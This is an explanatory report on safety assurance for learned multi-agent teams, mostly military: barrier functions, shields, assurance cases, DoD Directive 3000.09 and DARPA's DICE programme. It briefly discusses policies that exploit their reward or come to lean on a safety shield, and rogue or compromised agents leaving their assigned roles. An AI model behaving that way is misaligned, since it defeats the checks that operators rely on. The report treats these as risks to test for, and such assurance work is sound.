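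### Learning the barrier

A suitable h is easy to write for two slow vehicles but difficult for many fast ones with complicated physics. GCBF+ therefore trains one neural network to supply h and another to control each agent, using only what that agent observes nearby. The researchers trained the networks with eight simulated agents and tested them with up to 1,024.

In two environments with simple movement and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision, which leaves up to about 20 that did not. The success rate was lower with more complicated physics, but still above 55%.

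The researchers also tested the method on six small real drones, which swapped positions in 32 trials without a collision. A laptop calculated the drones' target accelerations and fixed base stations helped them determine their positions, so the trials did not test the method with the sensors and computers that a drone would have to carry in the field.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a valid barrier of this kind protects a team of any size, but they did not prove that their trained network is a valid barrier. Marzari and colleagues make the general point that a learned barrier only shifts the verification problem to a new network. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that every agent uses the same controller, which may not hold in a fleet with several suppliers.

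### Deadlock and conflicting backups

Two vehicles that meet on a narrow track could stop 40 m apart and stay there, because neither can continue without breaking the separation rule. In the GCBF+ simulations, the share of agents that reached their goals fell as the area became more crowded, probably because of deadlocks like this. A priority rule, such as having the higher-numbered vehicle reverse, could help if every vehicle used it. Stopping may also be dangerous in combat, and an enemy who discovered the separation rule could block a road with a decoy.

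Safety rules can also conflict. An aircraft at the edge of its permitted area, for example, may have to leave it to avoid colliding with another approaching from inside. Zhang and colleagues warn that separation rules for several pairs of agents, combined with limits on acceleration, can leave no permitted action. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

A backup that is safe for one aircraft may endanger its neighbour. The X-62A system turns in whichever direction is shorter. If two aircraft with this system converged slightly as they neared a boundary, the shorter turn for each could be towards the other. An aircraft that pulled up to avoid the ground could also climb into another's path. Singletary and colleagues describe integrated systems that handle ground and air collisions together. A team's backups would also need to be checked in combination, or separated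 in advance, for example by assigning each aircraft a different altitude.

### Sensor error and reliance on the shield

A safety controller can only use the data it receives. If two vehicles are 50 m apart but their sensors read 60 m, the barrier permits a closing speed of 10 m/s instead of 5 m/s. If engineers know the error never exceeds 10 m, they can subtract 10 m from every reading. This keeps the vehicles safe but slows them when the reading is accurate. No margin helps if a sensor misses the other vehicle entirely.

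A policy may also come to depend on its shield. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) used run-time assurance throughout training so that a simulated spacecraft could explore without breaking its safety limits. But if a shield corrects all dangerous actions, the reward may not discourage the policy from choosing them. A vehicle could learn to drive at full speed towards its neighbours because the shield always brakes in time. That vehicle would be dangerous if the shield failed or received bad data.

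Designers can discourage a policy from relying on the shield by subtracting points each time the shield intervenes. Testers can count the interventions and run the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off. They also need to test the policy with the shield on, because each correction changes what happens next and may lead the team into situations that the policy rarely met in training. A simulated enemy also needs testing with its shield on, since adding a shield may change its tactics and win rate.

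### Rules that engineers cannot yet write

All these methods need a rule that a program can check against measurements. Separation is a distance and a permitted area is a boundary on a map, so engineers can enforce both with a shield or a barrier.

The law of war's proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. No sensor measures expected harm or military advantage, and there is no agreed unit for weighing one against the other. The judgement may also depend on facts the aircraft has no data on, such as why people have gathered in a building.

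A commander's intent is equally hard to reduce to a margin h. It describes the purpose of an operation, so that subordinates can depart from the plan when circumstances change. A unit ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can escape might reasonably leave once they have all crossed. A shield that kept the unit within 100 m of the bridge would stop it from leaving even then, but a shield without that rule would also let it leave too early.

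Engineers can still enforce narrower rules, such as no firing within 500 m of a marked hospital, or no firing without a person's approval. The hospital rule would not protect an unmarked clinic, and an attack 600 m away could still be disproportionate. The approval rule fits military requirements for human judgement over the use of force. However, the shield can check only that someone approved the attack, not whether they had the time and information to judge it.

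## Assurance cases, military rules and the evidence they ask for

Tests, proofs, explanations and shields each support a different conclusion about a trained team, and whoever approves the team has to weigh them together. An assurance case sets out how they combine to support an overall claim about the team. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some important property such as safety. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in which the main claim branches into smaller ones, until each small claim rests on a test report, a proof or an expert review.

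### A short case for six search drones

Suppose engineers have trained six drones in a simulator to search a forest for a lost aircrew, and now want to fly them over an empty training area. Their main claim is that the chance of any two drones colliding is below 0.1% per mission, in winds of up to 10 m/s and with no more than two failed radios. They divide this claim into five smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
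|---|---|---|
| Drones that stay 10 m apart will not collide | Hazard analysis by engineers and pilots | Air from a neighbour's rotors may push a drone further than expected |
| The team stays 10 m apart in ordinary missions | 3,000 random simulated missions without a breach | Covers only the kinds of mission in the sample |
| No likely disturbance makes it fail | Searches for failures using gusts and lost messages | A better search might find one |
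| A shield stops any remaining dangerous approach | Proof for a model of the drones' movement | Needs accurate positions |
| The simulator matches real flight closely enough | Recorded flights of two drones | Nobody has flown all six together |

If the engineers were 95% sure of each claim, and the claims were independent, they could be only 77% sure that all five were true (0.95⁵). But the claims are not independent, because the random missions, the searches and the proof all rely on the same model of how the drones fly. An error in that model would undermine three rows of the table at once. The last claim is therefore the weakest part of the case. Another 10,000 simulated missions would not strengthen it, but a few dozen real flights with six drones would help a lot.

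The assurance case changes if the team never leaves the simulator and only helps a planner decide how many drones to buy. The main claim might then be that six drones find the crew within an hour in 80% of missions. The shield hardly matters for this claim, and the simulated camera is probably the weakest part of the case. If it spots people under trees too easily, the planner will buy too few drones.

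Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues collected the views of six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, at a workshop on inspection robots in 2024. By their standards, the six-drone case lacks an account of what the drones do in fallback modes, such as when a battery runs low, and evidence that an operator can step in. The regulators also wanted proof that the AI and the safety system are independent. If the shield and the policies use the same satellite position, one bad reading could make both fail.

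### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning system. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages.

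1. Safety scoping. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, identify the hazards, and decide which safety requirements the learned part has to meet.
2. Safety requirements. They restate these in terms that developers can work with. For a camera, this might be a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. A policy that controls a whole vehicle takes on the vehicle's requirements almost unchanged, because the safety of one action depends on what follows.
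3. Data management. There is no fixed dataset to inspect, since the simulator produces new data as the policy acts. The engineers check instead that the simulator is accurate and covers the intended conditions. They write a training plan and a test plan, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not get to see.
4. Model learning. The developers choose the reward, train the policy and run their own tests.
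5. Verification. The independent team looks for failures, using tests and, if possible, model checking.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the policy in the full system, try it in realistic missions, and log each error with the events that led to it.

Every stage adds an argument and its evidence to the safety case, and a failure sends the engineers back to an earlier stage.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle had enough energy for 250 time steps, in which it had to pass eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. They trained it for 500 episodes with everything in random positions. The last row of the table covers missions that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

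| Test | Missions | Reached the goal | Time in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | – | At least 60% | No more than 20 steps | At most 10% |
| Developers' tests | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps on average | 7.6% |
| Random verification tests | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps on average | 5.4% |
| Model checking | 5,000, to build the model | 60.4% | 17.5 steps on average | 5.8% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps on average | 7.6% |

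The vehicle passed all the general tests but missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Random tests are unlikely to reveal such a weakness, because if one mission in 50 started there, the overall success rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But every mission would start there if the depot were next to the obstacle.

The figures for reaching the goal are too imprecise to show whether the vehicle met the 60% requirement. With 500 missions, the margin of error around 60.8% is about four points either way, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The vehicle would have needed to succeed in about 64% of those missions to show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement. The 57.6% figure has a margin of about six points, so the true rate there might be above 60%.

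The result for unsafe zones is firmer, because an average of 23.5 steps is possible only if some missions went over the limit of 20. The limit applies to each mission, so an average below 20 does not show that the vehicle met it. The vehicle could average 15.5 steps by spending none in half its missions and 31 in the other half. The general tests therefore never established that the vehicle met this requirement.

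Two of the published formulas also contain apparent misprints. As printed, the reward formula adds 10 points for a collision, and the model-checking formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The trained vehicle rarely collided, so the code was presumably right. In a real safety case, a reviewer would have to compare the formulas with the code to be sure.

Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage to reconsider the training and test plans. They suggest that engineers could add a shield if a later version failed during deployment. Engineers would also look for signs that the policy had exploited its reward, for instance by learning to always drive in reverse, which might damage the load.

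### Requirements for a whole swarm

The delivery vehicle worked alone. AERoS adapts the original AMLAS stages to swarms, with emergent behaviour taking the place of the learned model. Its example is a group of robots that store and fetch coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote requirements for normal operation, for partial failure and for the worst acceptable case, including these:

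- The swarm has fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 m/s, or fewer than two if some robots are faulty.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots stand still for over ten seconds outside the delivery area.
- If half the robots have faults in half their wheel motors, the number standing still rises by less than 10%.
- A robot within 3 metres of a guest moves at less than 0.25 m/s.
- One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots.

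Some of these describe the swarm as a whole and have no equivalent for a single robot. They are useful models for a military team, which might have to keep searching after losing a third of its drones.

The numbers in such requirements have to be chosen carefully, however. Another requirement allows high-speed collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. If the swarm normally had almost one such collision a day, this would allow about one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no practical trial could measure. The effect of a percentage limit also depends on the size of the swarm. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is 20%, so the 10% rule forbids any robot from stopping. With 600 robots, the same rule allows 59 to stop, which could be enough to block a corridor.

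Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not taken an example through all six stages of AERoS. They suggest applying AMLAS to robots that learn individually, which AERoS does not cover. A team trained by MARL needs both, because its assurance case has to cover how the policies were learned and what they do together.

### One swarm at four levels of realism

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a five-robot version of the cloakroom in four ways. They built a formal model for the PRISM model checker, ran a simple simulator 1,000 times and a detailed one 10 times, and ran five trials with real robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds. The robots followed hand-written rules, wandering at random until they found a carrier to pick up. One requirement was that no robot ever enter a marked zone in front of the fire exit.

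The robots broke this rule at every level. The table shows how long, on average per run, robots were in the fire-exit zone or a buffer zone around it.

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the fire-exit zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement is good evidence that the designers need to change the swarm, but much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. If the requirement had allowed robots to spend up to 60 seconds in front of the exit, the swarm would have passed in the detailed simulator and failed in reality. Five real trials are too few to measure the gap between the two well, and the tracking cameras recorded each robot's position only 79% to 90% of the time.

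The four levels are also less independent than they seem. The researchers built the formal model from the simulators' data, so any error in that data would carry over to the model. The detailed simulator and the real robots ran the same control code, which makes the comparison fairer, but a mistake in the code would affect both.

The rule was also easy to break, because nothing in the robots' code kept them away from the exit. The researchers suggest adding a radio beacon there for the robots to avoid, then repeating the tests. That would be a harder test of the approach, because a swarm that seems to pass at every level may still fail in rare cases that 10 detailed simulations and five real runs would miss.

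### What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (March 2026). The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

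The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *"Autonomy in weapon systems"*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its other requirements are directly relevant to teams of agents trained with reinforcement learning.

- The weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Tests against a scripted opponent would not be enough, so programmes may need opponents trained to beat the finished policy.
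- It has to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. A shield can enforce limits of this kind.
- If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, for example when engineers retrain a team, it has to go through testing again.

Senior officials also have to review an autonomous weapon before development and before deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*). The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so each programme has to choose and defend its own. An assurance case is a natural place to do so.

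On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software that leads from detecting a target to attacking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for a more modest tightening of the definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Under the broader CSIS definition, a software commander trained with MARL that assigned drones to targets but never fired might need senior review.

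### Rules that reach a simulated force

A simulated force that only informs analysts is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the six search drones unless they were armed.

Accreditation is the rule that does apply to simulated forces used for analysis, and it approves a simulation only for a stated use. Retraining a learned force changes how the simulated enemy fights, even if the simulator's code stays the same. A sensible accreditation would therefore name the versions of both the policy and the simulator. Accreditation also matters for real weapons when simulated battles supply part of their test evidence.

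The Pentagon has separate guidance on testing AI-enabled systems, including a 2025 guidebook on testing during development. It is meant for systems that the armed forces plan to acquire, which could include a wargame with learned opponents but probably not a force that researchers train for a single study.

The UK's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, has a wider scope that covers AI throughout defence. It would apply to a learned enemy in a British planning tool as well as to a weapon. It relies on senior officers in each part of the ministry to take responsibility for how that part uses AI.

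Lighter rules make sense for a practice opponent that an instructor can switch off, but they are harder to justify for a study that informs a large purchase. People may notice a faulty controller because it crashes, whereas an air force misled by a study could buy the wrong aircraft and not find out until a war.

### DICE, a test of bounded emergence

DARPA plans to test whether designers can limit emergent behaviour in very large groups of AI agents. In its June 2026 call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, the agency asks for agents that organise themselves without a central controller, yet stay on mission and follow doctrine.

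Each agent would have an adaptor that coordinates with other agents and keeps its agent in its assigned role. One possible method is an auction, in which an agent that receives a mission bids for the part it can do and passes the rest on. If it later fails, the others hold a new auction for that part without replanning the whole mission.

| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
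| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | Comparison with a centrally controlled team |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | Team against team, with a focus on compromised agents |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | Team against team, with a focus on scale |

In the first phase, DARPA allows the number of messages needed to recover from a disruption to rise with the square of the number of agents, n². At that rate, 100,000 agents would need 10 billion messages, so in the last phase, when the groups are larger, DARPA wants the number to rise only in proportion to n.

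DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* says the agency expects "stochastic convergence with statistical guarantees, not strict determinism". "Controlled" in the program's name means that agents keep to their mission and roles within certain bounds, though they need not do the same thing every time.

Group size alone makes assurance difficult. Suppose each agent independently abandons its role in one mission out of a million. At least one agent will then do so in 0.05% of missions for a group of 500, and in 9.5% for a group of 100,000. Making each agent more reliable will not eliminate rogue agents from a very large group, so the group has to tolerate some.

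DARPA suggests measuring an agent's incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance)

where bias is the agent's systematic error and variance is how much its results scatter. An agent with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1 scores 0.1, which counts as fairly coherent even though it is reliably wrong. DARPA asks for separate measures of whether the agents stay aligned with the mission, and this example shows why the programme needs them.

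The evaluation has some of the same safeguards as AMLAS-RL. The organisation that runs the tests cannot also develop the coordination methods, and the developers will not receive the final scenarios before the last competition. But the testers will create failed and rogue agents simply by instructing them to misbehave, and the Go experiments suggest that an attacker trained against a finished system can find much worse weaknesses. Rival teams may look for some of these weaknesses in the later phases. A competition ranks the teams, but the best team's system could still fail too often to be usable.

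DICE is also only partly about MARL. Its agents will mainly use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or other data, and the developers cannot retrain those models. MARL is one of several options for coordinating the agents, alongside auctions and voting schemes that tolerate dishonest members. The simulator does not need detailed physics, and the agency will not fund tests on physical platforms. DARPA's programme page, *DICE*, also excludes developing or deploying real autonomous systems. Success would therefore show more about how to coordinate and test large groups of agents than about whether a learned policy can safely fly an aircraft.

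Proposals were due on 25 August 2026, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards. The agency told bidders to assume a start date of 1 February 2027, which would put the first formal comparison in September 2027.

### How fast to field autonomous teams

The US military's AI strategy of January 2026, which also launched Ender's Foundry, favours speed. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe the strategy as making AI central to national power. They also report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has used too little AI and must now adopt it quickly everywhere. Supporters of this view argue that rivals are building AI into their own forces, so a slow adopter could lose its advantage and its power to deter.

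Revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

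A September 2026 memo sets out procedures to speed up the use of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must accept relevant test results from other services and grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

Counting delay as a risk is reasonable. Suppose a base loses one aircraft a month to drones and a new defence would halve the losses. Six more months of testing would mean losing three aircraft that the defence could have saved. If the tests would at best prevent a fault that would lead to the loss of one aircraft, the base should not wait. This calculation, however, depends on an estimate of the damage from undiscovered faults. Engineers may have years of experience with jammers, but for a team of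 trained agents the estimate has to come largely from the tests that a faster process would cut short.

Annett and Giordano warn that pressure to adopt AI quickly can make institutions less willing to evaluate it thoroughly or change course. They want commanders to remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI. Their concern is plausible, but they give no example of a system that failed because it was adopted too quickly.

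Combining several systems in a team is a more specific reason for caution. If officials approve ten systems separately, all 45 possible pairs may remain untested. Any of these pairs could clash, like the vehicles that learned to pass on different sides. The September memo requires a new safety review only if a material change creates new risk. Officials could treat a new partner or a software update as such a change, but they would have to recognise the risk first.

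Interim approval might sometimes satisfy both sides. A commander could use three vehicles in an empty area under close supervision and collect real data while engineers continued testing. The results would not automatically justify using 30 vehicles, or using the same three against an enemy who had studied them.

The schedules leave limited time for such trials. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered planning for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, under an initiative called Project Agincourt. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the initiative emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and that the Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and weapons by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028. If DICE starts as planned, its main competition on resisting compromised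 agents will take place in December 2028, and its trial with 100,000 agents a year later. The Army's first autonomous units will presumably be far smaller than the DICE trial, so the Army need not wait for DICE, but it will need its own evidence of how the vehicles in those units behave together.
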